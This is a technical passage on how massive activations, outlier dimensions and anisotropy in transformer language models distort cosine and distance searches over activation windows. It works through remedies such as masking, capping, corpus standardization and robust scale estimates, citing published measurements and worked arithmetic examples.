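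To check that position matters more than meaning, the same group placed every token in the vocabularies of seven models at the start of a text. Between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens spiked there, but they rarely spiked at later positions. Periods and newlines spike for a related reason. In the early layers they attend mostly to themselves, even though other tokens are available, so they behave much like a first token.

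Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of the second step. The formula with λₖ assumes that the nonlinear function hardly changes its input at spiking tokens, and they found that this was approximately true in only one of six models. They attribute the spike to a single dimension, the "gating channel", of the normalized input to the feed-forward part. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this is dimension 894. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 in that dimension and less than 2 in every other, while the other tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in dimension 894.

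They also show why a moderate input can have such a large effect. As the value x in the gating channel grows, the output approaches x² times a vector that depends only on the model's weights. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, that vector is almost entirely one column of the last weight matrix, and that column's few large entries determine the spike's shape. When they fed random vectors into the layer, it produced massive activations if the largest value was in dimension 894, but not if it was in any of the other dimensions they tried.

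In real texts, however, other parts of the first token's vector probably contribute along with the gating channel. When Mao and colleagues set that channel to zero at the first token, the token's share of attention in the next layer stayed near 0.89. It fell to about 0.46 only when they made the channel's value strongly negative.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the normalization step before the feed-forward part also contributes to massive activations. At layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, its learned weights enlarge the first token's vector much more than the others. From that layer on, the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction for different inputs, although this model adds no special start token that could explain the similarity. A search can therefore match the openings of two unrelated texts.

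### Function and later revisions

Massive activations help create attention sinks. A token's attention weights must add up to one, so some token must receive the weight even when no earlier token is relevant. A token with nearly the same normalized vector in every text can serve as a reliable default.

In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that models depend on these values. Setting just four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B destroyed its predictions, while setting them to their average over many texts did no damage. Owen and colleagues repeated the test on 18 models and got a more varied picture. The table gives the perplexity on Wikipedia text for six of them:

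| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |

Zeroing massive activations is therefore almost harmless in some models and ruinous in others, and Owen and colleagues found nothing that clearly predicts which. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Holding the values of three dimensions fixed in Llama-3-8B removed its attention sink, but models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, apparently produce their sinks in other ways.

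The last column matters most for a search. Replacing the values with their average changed nothing, so their exact size carries hardly any information about the text, and a distance can ignore them with little loss. This holds even for LLaMA-2-7B, because the researcher removes the values from a recording after the model has run, which doesn't affect the model.

Owen and colleagues confirmed that massive activations are few and confined to fixed dimensions, but also found exceptions to the earlier description. OLMo-2 7B had none, and in several Gemma models the values kept growing with depth. In Falcon-7B and two sizes of Gemma 3, massive activations also occurred at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold", so a list of delimiters isn't enough to find them.

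Training choices also affect the size of massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that the largest activation was 3,818 with the usual design and 520 with an additional normalization at the output of each block. The model with the additional normalization predicted slightly better and had almost as many attention sinks. The researchers conclude that massive activations are a by-product of the usual design and that models don't need them.

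*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) argues the opposite. Vemula split the residual stream of small models into a scratch channel and a protected channel for the output. He expected the protected channel to have no spikes if they were only a by-product, but it still developed one at the start token, though smaller than in a standard model. His models had at most 290 million parameters, so this is modest evidence about large ones. The two results are compatible if training can shrink the values while the start token keeps its special role. Either way, it is safer to measure each new model than to assume that a recent design has solved the problem.

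### An example with one spike

In this illustrative example, each window has eight tokens, and each token's vector has length 30. Some windows also have a spike, which is a value of 1,000 at one token in a dimension that is otherwise near zero. The first pair of windows is unrelated (their vectors are orthogonal), but both have the spike at the same offset. The second pair is identical except that only one window has the spike.

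| Pair | Flattened cosine | Raw distance | Mean token cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, shared spike | 0.993 | 120 | 0.12 |
| Identical, one spike | 0.085 | 1,000 | 0.88 |

Flattened cosine and raw distance both rank the unrelated pair as the better match. A window has a squared length of 8 × 30² = 7,200 without the spike and 1,007,200 with it. Only the spikes overlap in the unrelated windows, so their dot product is 1,000 × 1,000 and their cosine is 1,000,000/1,007,200 = 0.993. The cosine for the second pair, where only one window has the spike, is 7,200/√(7,200 × 1,007,200) = 0.085.

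With raw distance, equal spikes cancel when one window is subtracted from the other, so the unrelated pair stays √(2 × 7,200) = 120 apart, as it would be without them. But in the second pair, the unmatched spike puts two otherwise identical windows 1,000 apart. A search using raw distance therefore misses good matches, and a window with a rare spike looks like an anomaly because it has no close neighbor.

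Real spikes don't cancel exactly. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest spike averaged 2,557 over 100 texts with a standard deviation of 141, so the spikes in two texts typically differ by about √2 × 141 ≈ 200. In this example, that difference would exceed the distance of 120 between unrelated windows. A raw search among windows that start with the first token would then sort mostly by spike size.

Mean token cosine restores the right order because a spike can affect only one of the eight terms. The unrelated pair gets 0.12 because one token out of eight matches almost perfectly, and the identical pair loses 0.12 because one token fails to match. The error shrinks as windows get longer. Recording the normalized copy of the stream has much the same effect, since normalization gives every token the same length before the learned weights apply. (Within-window z-normalization also limits how much one dimension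 can contribute, by a different route.)

The position of the spike determines which false matches appear. Only the opening window of a text contains the first token, always at offset zero. With flattened cosine, the opening windows of 1,000 documents would all match each other almost perfectly and could fill the top of the results. A period in the middle of a text falls into eight windows, each of which can match the corresponding window in another document. If a first token and a period in the same document spike in the same proportions, flattened cosine ignores the difference in size and matches the opening window with the one that starts at the period.

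### Finding the affected tokens

A sample of a few hundred passages should be enough to find the usual locations, although rare words that spike may need more. The procedure is as follows:

1. Record the passages in exactly the format that the search will use, at 32-bit precision.
2. For each layer of interest, plot the largest absolute value at each token and the largest in each dimension. Massive activations show up as isolated peaks in both plots.
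3. Sort the values by size and look for a gap between the massive ones and the rest.
4. For each layer, list the affected tokens with their text, position, dimension and value.

In LLaMA2-13B, a clear gap separates the two largest values, 1,264 and 781, from the third, which is 51. Mixtral has no such gap. Its five largest values are 7,100, 5,296, 1,015, 468 and 303, and the hundredth largest is 91. A researcher has to choose a cutoff for Mixtral, and should check whether the results depend on it.

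The cutoff of 100 is also too high for small models, which show the same pattern at lower values. McClendon and colleagues instead take the largest dimension at the token with the largest activations. They measure how far the top few values stand out by sorting the values and finding the largest ratio between neighbors. They also warn against assuming that the first token is the affected one, because the position varied between training runs.

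An attention map can't replace these plots, because some of the models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained had strong attention sinks without massive activations. The vector at such a sink may still be unusual, but it doesn't cause the same numerical problem in a distance calculation.

### Excluding, capping and masking

No published work seems to test these remedies on distances between activation windows, so the comparison below relies on arithmetic and on where the spikes occur. The table applies three of the remedies to the earlier example. It omits exclusion because that would remove both pairs from the search.

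| Treatment | Cosine, unrelated pair | Cosine, identical pair | Distance, unrelated pair | Distance, identical pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.993 | 0.085 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Cap at 100 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 120 | 100 |
| Cap at 30 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 120 | 30 |
| Mask the dimension | 0 | 1 | 120 | 0 |

**Excluding** means dropping every window that contains an affected token. If only the first token spikes, this removes one window per text. A spike in the middle removes up to m windows, and these losses accumulate in models like Mixtral. If one token in ten were affected, at random positions, only 0.9⁸ = 43% of eight-token windows would remain. Exclusion also makes it impossible to find motifs that involve the affected tokens, such as a computation that always happens at the first period.

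One can also keep the window and skip only the affected token. With the running sums described for raw distance and mean token cosine, this means setting the comparison to zero for every token pair that includes an affected token, counting the remaining pairs in a second running sum, and dividing the first sum by the second. Some windows then have fewer tokens to compare, which makes their scores noisier.

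**Capping** replaces every value beyond a limit with the limit itself. It keeps all the windows and also reduces spikes that the sample missed, which is useful for a model such as Gemma 3, where ordinary words can produce spikes. The limit has to be low, because at 100, the threshold in the definition, the two pairs in the example are still almost tied. The largest value at unaffected tokens is a better starting point. In LLaMA2-7B, a cap of 10.6 would change only about 100 of 40,000 values. Even with a low cap, a shared spike leaves a small false similarity, and the cap may flatten large values that carry information.

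**Masking** deletes the affected dimensions at all tokens and keeps every window in the search. For LLaMA2-7B, it removes 2 of 4,096 dimensions. This also discards whatever those two dimensions encode at ordinary tokens, which is probably little, though nobody seems to have measured it for this purpose. Smaller spikes may remain in other dimensions, so the plots are worth repeating after masking.

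Masking can also give the affected token too much weight. In the example, the ordinary part of its vector has length 30 and the spike 1,000, so the ordinary part makes up only 3% of the length of the normalized vector that the next layer receives. With the spike masked, the token counts as much as any other in the comparison. A match there may reflect content that the middle layers barely use, although it becomes visible again once the late layers cancel the spike.

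Capping and masking both work only if the spike is confined to a few columns. If someone has rotated the model for compression, a value of 1,000 may be spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, with only 1000/√4096 ≈ 15.6 in each. The spike then doesn't stand out in a plot by dimension, but it does in a plot of vector lengths, because the token's vector is still about 1,000 long. Instead of masking columns, you can subtract each vector's component along the spike's direction.

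When massive activations occur only at the first token, excluding that token is the simplest choice and loses almost nothing. Masking is better when many tokens have them, perhaps with a cap as a safeguard. Whatever the choice, the sample used for corpus standardization should also omit these tokens, because they inflate the standard deviations.

### Start tokens and prompt formats

Many models take a special start token before the text. If the token is present, the spike usually occurs there, so excluding that position removes none of the text. Without the token, the spike generally moves to the first word, so excluding it removes that word from the comparison.

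Owen and colleagues found that some models, including Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, have massive activations only when the start token is present. These models need the token to work properly, so leaving it out is not a good way to get clean activations. Without it, the perplexity of Gemma-7B on Wikipedia text rose from 6.4 to about 311 million.

Prompt formats can also move spikes at delimiters. In LLaMA2-7B, the second spike falls on the first period or newline in the whole input. A chat template that puts a newline before the user's text should therefore move that spike away from the text's first period. If only half of a corpus uses the template, the same sentence can have a spike in one half and not in the other, and a search on raw activations would place the two copies far apart.

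Cutting long documents into pieces creates more spikes, because the first token of each piece becomes the first token of a model input. With pieces of 128 tokens, a spike appears every 128 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence. Once the pieces are rejoined, these spikes look like a regular motif. Any change to the start token, the template or the length of the pieces requires a new list of affected tokens.

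## Outlier dimensions: measuring them and scaling each dimension

Outlier dimensions stand out at so many tokens that leaving out a few tokens, which works for massive activations, doesn't help. The usual remedy is rescaling every dimension with statistics from a large sample of text. How much this changes search results depends on whether an outlier dimension stands out because of its mean or its variance.

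### A large mean and a large variance

Suppose a model has 768 dimensions, and 767 of them vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The last dimension is 100 at every token. (The formulas in this part are derivations.) Two unrelated tokens have a cosine similarity of about 10,000/10,767 = 0.93, because the shared value dominates both the dot product and the vectors' lengths. Their Euclidean distance is about √(2 × 767) = 39 with or without that dimension, because its equal values cancel when the vectors are subtracted.

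Although every cosine is close to 1, the ranking still contains information. Let c be the constant value, and let a and b be the other 767 entries of the two vectors. If c is much larger than the lengths of a and b, then

1 − cos ≈ ‖a − b‖² / (2c²).

Cosine therefore ranks pairs almost exactly as Euclidean distance on the other dimensions would. The same holds for windows when the squared differences are summed over their tokens. A search that uses cosine to ignore vector length would thus still depend on length. Subtracting the mean from the last dimension fixes this.

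Now suppose the last dimension has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. It accounts for 93% of the variance and largely determines the ranking under both measures, but the average cosine between unrelated tokens is close to zero and so doesn't reveal the problem. Two tokens mostly get a high cosine if their values in that dimension have the same sign, and a strongly negative one if the signs differ. Subtracting the mean doesn't help because the mean is already 0, so the dimension has to be divided by its standard deviation.

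A dimension's influence on the ranking can be much greater than its share of the variance. If the values are normally distributed, a dimension's contribution to the variation in squared distances grows with the fourth power of its standard deviation. Among 4,096 independent dimensions, one with 9% of the variance would account for 98% of the variation in squared distances if the others shared the rest equally, and one with 1% would account for 29%. Real dimensions are correlated and unequal, which lowers these figures, but a share of a few percent is still worth investigating.

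### Measuring how much a few dimensions matter

The cosine between vectors u and v is a sum over dimensions, so it splits into contributions. Dimension k contributes

uₖvₖ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

For the flattened cosine between windows X and Y, the numerator becomes the sum of xₜₖyₜₖ over the m tokens and the denominator becomes ‖X‖ ‖Y‖. Averaging over many random pairs shows which dimensions push up the typical cosine. To find out whether they also decide which pairs are similar, a removal test is needed:

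1. Compute the cosine for a large number of random pairs.
2. Delete the k dimensions with the largest average contributions and compute the cosines again.
3. Correlate the old cosines with the new ones and square the result to get r².

If r² is close to 1, the remaining dimensions give nearly the same similarities. If r² is close to 0, the deleted dimensions determined the similarities. For Euclidean distance, the test deletes the dimensions with the largest variances.

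Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, introduced this test and applied it to GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Each has 12 layers and 768 dimensions. They ran 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia through the models in pieces of 128 tokens and compared 500,000 random pairs of tokens at every layer. The table shows some of the late layers:

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the top dimension | r² without 1 dimension | r² without 3 dimensions |
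|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 27.5% | 0.967 | 0.352 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97.3% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

In layer 11 of XLNet, one dimension accounted for over 99% of the expected cosine. The top dimension of XLNet's last layer had a mean of 180, while the other dimensions averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. No dimension accounted for more than 11% of the expected cosine in Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single vector regardless of context. Removing five dimensions from the transformers lowered the average cosine to 0.25 or less at every layer.

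The table also shows that a dimension's share of the average cosine doesn't determine how much removing it changes the similarities. The top dimension supplied most of the average cosine in both the last layer of GPT-2 and layer 11 of BERT. Removing it left the similarities largely intact in GPT-2 (r² = 0.819) but changed them almost completely in BERT (r² = 0.046). The GPT-2 dimension mainly added a constant, while the BERT dimension varied enough to determine which tokens looked alike. GPT-2's similarity ranking changed drastically only after three dimensions were removed.

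There is less evidence on Euclidean distance. The paper prints identical cosine and Euclidean results for RoBERTa and XLNet, which looks like a copying error, so only GPT-2 and BERT provide separate evidence. The results for removing three and five dimensions are also identical in all four transformers, so it is unclear what removing the fourth and fifth adds. In layer 9 of GPT-2, removing the three most variable dimensions left an r² of 0.002. Massive activations at first tokens are a likely cause. The sample includes the first token of every 128-token piece, so about 1.6% of pairs contain at least one first token, and the huge distances in those pairs can dominate a correlation.

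Other measurements in the paper fit this explanation. The most variable dimensions had distinctive values at periods and at position zero, the first token of the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens at position zero had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens at other positions. In RoBERTa, the average for tokens at other positions was 0.564. Repeating the removal test without first excluding the tokens with massive activations would therefore mix the two problems.

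Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the dimensions that dominate cosine have as much influence on the model's predictions. They set one dimension at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how far the predictions shifted. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant dimensions barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Removing an outlier dimension often had more effect than removing an ordinary one, but far less than its influence on cosine would suggest.

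A motif search also needs a check on nearest neighbors, because r² over random pairs is a poor measure of whether they change. Two close pairs can swap ranks while the overall correlation stays high. A more direct test is to find the ten nearest neighbors of each of a few hundred windows, delete the suspect dimensions, search again, and count how many neighbors stay the same.

### Variance shares in newer models

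Outlier dimensions are usually less extreme in newer models, at least at the last layer. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) examined eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 14 billion parameters. On average, the top dimension held about 9% of the variance (ranging from 1% to 17% across models), and the top five held about 19% (4% to 31%). By the calculation above, even a dimension with 9% of the variance could dominate a ranking.

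At the middle layers, nearly all the variance in these eight models lay along a single direction. Chakraborty and colleagues interpret this as compression of the representation, but massive activations could produce the same result. For example, if LLaMA2-7B's largest spike of 2,622 occurs once in every 100 tokens, it adds a variance of about 68,000. If 4,096 ordinary dimensions each have a standard deviation of 0.3, they add only about 370 in total. (This is a rough calculation, not a test of the eight models.)

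*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) supports the link between large values and concentrated variance. Activations reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B, where they grew gradually with depth. In models with large middle-layer activations, one or two principal components explained 50–90% of the variance at those layers, while the other models needed hundreds of components. This seems to conflict with the concentration that Chakraborty and colleagues found in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The studies may have sampled different tokens, and including or excluding the first token could account for a gap this large.

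*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that two principal components accounted for 98% of the variance in Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, at the layer where different languages shared the most structure. A principal component can combine many dimensions, so a model can have a dominant direction without any outlier dimension. In that case, scaling each dimension separately may not remove the direction.

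*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested whether the top dimension's share of the variance predicts when cosine performs poorly. It compared 19 similarity measures on sentence embeddings from 19 models, using seven datasets of sentence pairs labeled for similarity, paraphrase or inference. In nine models, the top dimension held more than 1% of the variance. The best alternative to cosine improved the rank correlation with the labels by an average of 0.055 in those models, and by only 0.001 in the other ten. Across all 19 models, the top dimension's share had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the improvement.

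GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of the variance in one dimension and an average cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. But Parupudi averaged GPT-2's token vectors over each sentence. If the average included the first token, its massive activation was divided by the number of tokens, so part of the 41% may just reflect differences in sentence length. The share of variance in one dimension is still a quick warning sign, but it should be measured on the vectors the search will use, after removing massive activations.

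### Last-layer dimensions that favor frequent words

Outlier dimensions at the last layer often have an identifiable function. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) recorded the last-layer activations of eight models at the end of 50,000 text fragments. They pooled the absolute values of all dimensions and called the top 1% extreme. A dimension counted as an outlier if its median activation over the fragments was extreme. Each model had between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand. Most of these were not outliers at earlier layers.

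When Macocco and colleagues set all the outlier dimensions to zero, next-token accuracy fell from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12b and from 49.9% to 32.2% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect. Without its outlier dimensions, Pythia-12b predicted 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504. With only its outlier dimensions, it predicted 195 different tokens and chose "the" 15,272 times.

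A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final vector with a learned vector for that token. The outlier dimensions raise the scores of frequent tokens by a nearly constant amount, which the other dimensions have to outweigh when a rarer word fits better. When Pythia-12b predicted "States", for example, its 36 outlier dimensions still added much more to the score for "the" than to the score for "States", but the other 5,084 dimensions more than made up the difference.

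Five of the eight models followed this pattern. In OPT-13b and Gemma-9b, removing the outlier dimensions hardly changed accuracy. In Stable-12b it lowered accuracy, but the model then predicted fewer distinct tokens instead of more.

These results seem at odds with the small effects that Timkey and van Schijndel found in GPT-2 and XLNet, but the two studies used different models and definitions, and Macocco and colleagues removed all the outlier dimensions at once. Together, the studies suggest that outlier dimensions can carry useful information but get far too much weight in a distance, which is a reason to scale them down instead of deleting them.

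In a last-layer search, the nearly constant part of the outlier dimensions raises all cosines but cancels in Euclidean distance. Their variation partly tracks how common the predicted word is. Two windows may therefore match because the model predicts words like "the" and "of" at the same offsets, and this match could be mistaken for a more specific similarity.

### Mean subtraction, standardization and ranks

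Timkey and van Schijndel compared several corrections by how well the resulting similarities agreed with human judgments. They built a vector for each of 1,894 words by averaging the word's activations over 200 to 500 sentences, then computed similarities for 4,577 word pairs from four datasets of human ratings.

- **Subtracting the mean** helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions had very high variance.
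- **Standardization**, which also divides by the standard deviation, worked best overall. It improved on the original vectors everywhere except in the early layers of BERT.
- **Ranks** replace the entries of a vector by their order from smallest to largest. They helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardization.

Removing the leading directions also generally worked, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. After correction, similarity scores from the last layers matched human judgments about as well as those from the middle layers, or better, so their poor results before correction came largely from the similarity measure. This is good evidence for standardizing when comparing averaged word vectors, but weaker evidence for doing so with activation windows, where the differences between individual occurrences matter.

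In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) subtract the mean before computing any similarity, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, but keep the outlier dimensions in their main results. In a separate analysis, they found that omitting those dimensions improved their predictions of how the average vector for each token changes from layer to layer. Mean subtraction alone may therefore not fully remove the effect of outlier dimensions in newer models either.

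Corpus standardization for a window search takes four steps:

1. Record a large and varied sample of text at the layer of interest, in the same format as the search. Leave out the first few positions and any other tokens with massive activations.
2. Compute the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of each dimension k over all the sampled tokens.
3. Replace every activation xₜₖ in the search data by (xₜₖ − μₖ)/σₖ, using the same μₖ and σₖ for all windows.
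4. Run the raw or cosine search on the result.

The number of separate texts matters as well as the number of tokens, because tokens from one text resemble each other. Chakraborty and colleagues found that measures of how a model's variance is spread were unreliable with 10 prompts but ranked the models consistently with 100 or more. They didn't test the standard deviations of single dimensions, so these are still worth comparing between two halves of the sample.

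For Euclidean distance, the means cancel and only the division matters:

D² = Σₜ Σₖ (xₜₖ − yₜₖ)² / σₖ².

Every dimension now contributes 2 to the expected squared difference between two random tokens. Two unrelated windows should therefore have a squared distance of about 2md, a useful reference point. With m = 8 and d = 768, the distance is about 111. In the earlier example, the dimension with a standard deviation of 100 drops from 93% of the expected squared distance to 1/768, or 0.13%.

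Scaling each dimension matters for distances because they don't use learned weights for the dimensions. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tries to recover answers that a model conceals, using dot products between its activations and a direction computed from examples. In Gemma 3, standardizing the dimensions raised the recognition score from 0.389 to 0.735. By contrast, *LLM Microscope* (2025) found that standardization made virtually no difference to classifiers trained on a model's activations. A classifier can offset a dimension's scale by learning a smaller or larger weight.

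Ranks can be computed without a corpus. A window search can use them by replacing each token's d entries with their ranks within that token, then running a raw Euclidean search. Ignoring ties, every token's ranks have the same variance, so this orders windows by their average Spearman correlation (the correlation between ranks). Parupudi found that, in the nine models with a dominant dimension, a rank-based measure gained 0.053 over cosine and Manhattan distance gained 0.028.

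The main drawback of ranks is that they keep differences between the dimensions' means. If those differences are much larger than the variation from token to token, the dimensions have nearly the same ranking in every token, so all tokens look alike. Subtracting the corpus mean first avoids this, but then ranks need a corpus too.

| Treatment | Large mean | Large variance | Result changes if the space is rotated |
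|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction | Removed | Unchanged | No |
| Corpus standardization | Removed | Equalized | Yes |
| Ranks within each token | Limited | Limited | Yes |

### When standardization goes wrong

The following examples are derivations, since no published study seems to test these failures on distances between activation windows.

**Standardization raises the influence of dimensions that barely vary, which can give noise too much weight.** Suppose 100 dimensions carry information and have a standard deviation of 1, while 900 contain only noise and have a standard deviation of 0.01. Two tokens match perfectly in the informative dimensions but have unrelated noise. With raw distance, they are 3% as far apart as a random pair. After standardization, they are 95% as far apart, because 900 of the 1,000 equally weighted dimensions are noise.

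Dividing by √(σₖ² + ε²) instead of σₖ, where ε is a small constant, reduces this problem. With ε = 0.1, the matching tokens in this example are 29% as far apart as a random pair. A tenth of the median standard deviation is a reasonable starting value for ε, but the results should be checked with a few other values. Another compromise is to divide by √σₖ, which shrinks the differences in scale between dimensions without removing them.

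Rounding can also create noise. Many models use the bfloat16 format, which rounds values between 128 and 256 to whole numbers. A dimension that stays near 180 and varies by only 0.3 is therefore recorded in steps of 1, and the rounding error is about as large as the real variation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives this error the same weight as a useful signal. Saving the activations at 32-bit precision doesn't recover the lost digits if the model ran in bfloat16.

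**The statistics depend on the corpus.** Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, measured how the mean activation changes with the type of text in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. The measurements use the normalized input to the feed-forward part and exclude the first 16 positions. The mean vector from one sample of prose had a cosine of 0.97–0.98 with the mean from other prose, 0.76–0.84 with the mean from code, and close to zero with the mean from a single repeated token.

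If the prose and code means have equal length and a cosine of 0.8, subtracting the prose mean from code activations leaves a shared component √(2 − 2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63 times as long as the original mean. Code windows would then all have higher cosines with each other simply because they are code. In a mixed corpus, the overall mean lies between the two, so subtracting it leaves a shared component in both groups. Subtracting separate means for prose and code removes these components but also hides real differences between the two, so it only makes sense if the search should ignore the type of text.

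Tuomi also shows that the mean direction keeps most units in Phi-2's feed-forward blocks off by default. Removing this direction at layer 10 while the model ran raised the share of strongly active units about ninefold. A search can still leave out the mean, since a component that all windows share can't help tell them apart. But a researcher who later asks why a unit stayed off during a motif has to add the mean back.

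**Massive activations distort the scale.** Suppose a dimension normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but takes the value 1,000 at one token in 1,000. These spikes raise the standard deviation to √1000 ≈ 32. Standardization then shrinks the dimension's ordinary variation 32-fold, so that variation contributes about a thousandth of what it would without the spikes to squared distances. If a spike occurs at the start of every 128-token piece, the standard deviation rises to 88.

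### Estimating the scale robustly

If the affected tokens are known, leaving them out of the sample solves the problem. Robust estimates are useful when the list may be incomplete. The most common one uses the median absolute deviation:

1. Find the median of the dimension.
2. Compute each value's absolute distance from that median, and take the median of those distances.
3. Multiply by 1.4826, which makes the result equal the standard deviation for normally distributed values.

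A capped estimate instead limits every value to within three standard deviations of the mean and recomputes the standard deviation. One round often isn't enough, because the spike inflates the first estimate and therefore the cap. The table applies both methods to the spike of 1,000 at one token in 1,000, where the other tokens have a standard deviation of 1.

| Estimate | Estimated standard deviation | Size of the spike after scaling |
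|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.6 | 32 |
| Capped once | 3.2 | 313 |
| Capped twice | 1.05 | 957 |
| Median-based | 1.0 | about 1,000 |

A better scale estimate preserves the dimension's ordinary variation, but it also leaves the spike almost at its full size, as the last column shows. A robust scale therefore has to be combined with a cap or mask on the activations used in the search. Capping the values only while estimating the scale still lets the spike distort the distances.

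Median-based scaling can turn a dimension that responds strongly to a minority of tokens into a new outlier that dominates the search. Suppose 90% of tokens have values near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other 10% have the value 5. The ordinary standard deviation is 1.5, so scaling by it puts the second group about 3 units above the mean. The median-based estimate is about 0.11 because the minority barely affects it, so scaling by it puts that group about 44 units away. This is a realistic risk, since Timkey and van Schijndel often found two separate clusters of values in the most variable dimensions, with one cluster belonging to a specific token or position.

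Capped estimates are less prone to this because they keep more of the minority's influence. In this example, the value 5 lies just within three standard deviations of the mean, so the cap doesn't change it. The only published evidence on capping is a related test in which Chakraborty and colleagues capped the five most variable dimensions at three standard deviations and recomputed two measures of how evenly each model spreads its variance. The ranking of the eight models stayed the same. But whole-model summaries can be stable even if many windows get new nearest neighbors, so this result doesn't show that capping is unnecessary in a search.

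Once the known massive activations are removed from the sample, the ordinary standard deviation is usually the best choice, with a small ε to limit the influence of noisy dimensions. The median-based estimate is still useful as a check. The ordinary estimate divided by the median-based one is about 1 for a normally distributed dimension. A much higher ratio points to leftover spikes or to a meaningful minority of tokens, and a plot of the dimension's values shows which.

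## Anisotropy: removing leading directions and whitening

Corpus standardization gives every dimension the same variance but doesn't remove the correlations between dimensions. If each pair of 768 standardized dimensions has a correlation of only 0.1, a single direction still holds 10% of the total variance. Anisotropy includes both this case and outlier dimensions. Activation vectors are anisotropic when they cluster around a shared direction or vary mostly along a few directions, which makes unrelated vectors look similar. The corrections in this section therefore work on directions instead of individual dimensions.

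### Measuring anisotropy

The measurements start from a sample of token vectors without massive activations. Let μ be the sample's mean vector and C its covariance matrix, a d × d table of the average products of two dimensions' deviations from their means. The eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of C are the principal components. They are at right angles to each other, and the sample's variance along vᵢ is the eigenvalue λᵢ, sorted from largest to smallest. Five diagnostics are common:

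| Diagnostic | Definition | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine | Average cosine of random pairs | A dominant direction whose average value is zero |
| Mean-norm ratio | ‖μ‖ divided by the average vector length | The same |
| Top dimension's share | Largest variance of a dimension / total variance | A dominant direction that mixes many dimensions |
| Top component's share | λ₁ / Σλᵢ | A group of several large directions |
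| Participation ratio | (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² | Whether one direction dominates or several do |

The mean cosine and the mean-norm ratio measure nearly the same thing. If all vectors have the same length, the mean cosine is about the square of the mean-norm ratio. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) reports both for three models trained on code. Across the layers of CodeLlama, the mean-norm ratio ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. Squaring it gives 0.72 to 0.98, close to the measured mean cosines of 0.74 to 0.97.

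Both diagnostics mainly reflect the mean vector. Subtracting the mean brings them close to zero however the variance is distributed, so a low mean cosine after centering doesn't show that the variance is well spread.

The top dimension's share of the variance depends on the model's axes. Suppose a direction that uses all 768 dimensions equally holds 90% of the variance, and the rest is spread evenly. Each dimension then holds 0.13% of the variance, while the top principal component holds 90%.

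The participation ratio runs from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to d, when it is spread evenly. A value of 4 can mean either that four directions share the variance equally or that one direction holds half of it and 767 others share the rest equally. A low value also doesn't mean that the model has lost information, a point *In Machina N400* (2025) makes about a language model processing sentences with and without semantic errors. From about layer 12, the participation ratio was lower for the sentences with errors, which the study attributes to variance concentrating along fewer axes.

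For normally distributed vectors with participation ratio PR, one can derive that the squared distances between random tokens have a standard deviation of √(2/PR) times their mean. When PR is 2, the standard deviation equals the mean, so many unrelated tokens lie close together by chance. When PR is 200, it is 10% of the mean, which makes an unusually close pair easier to recognize in a search.

The diagnostics can disagree sharply, as these figures from Parupudi show. The participation ratio appears here as a share of the number of dimensions.

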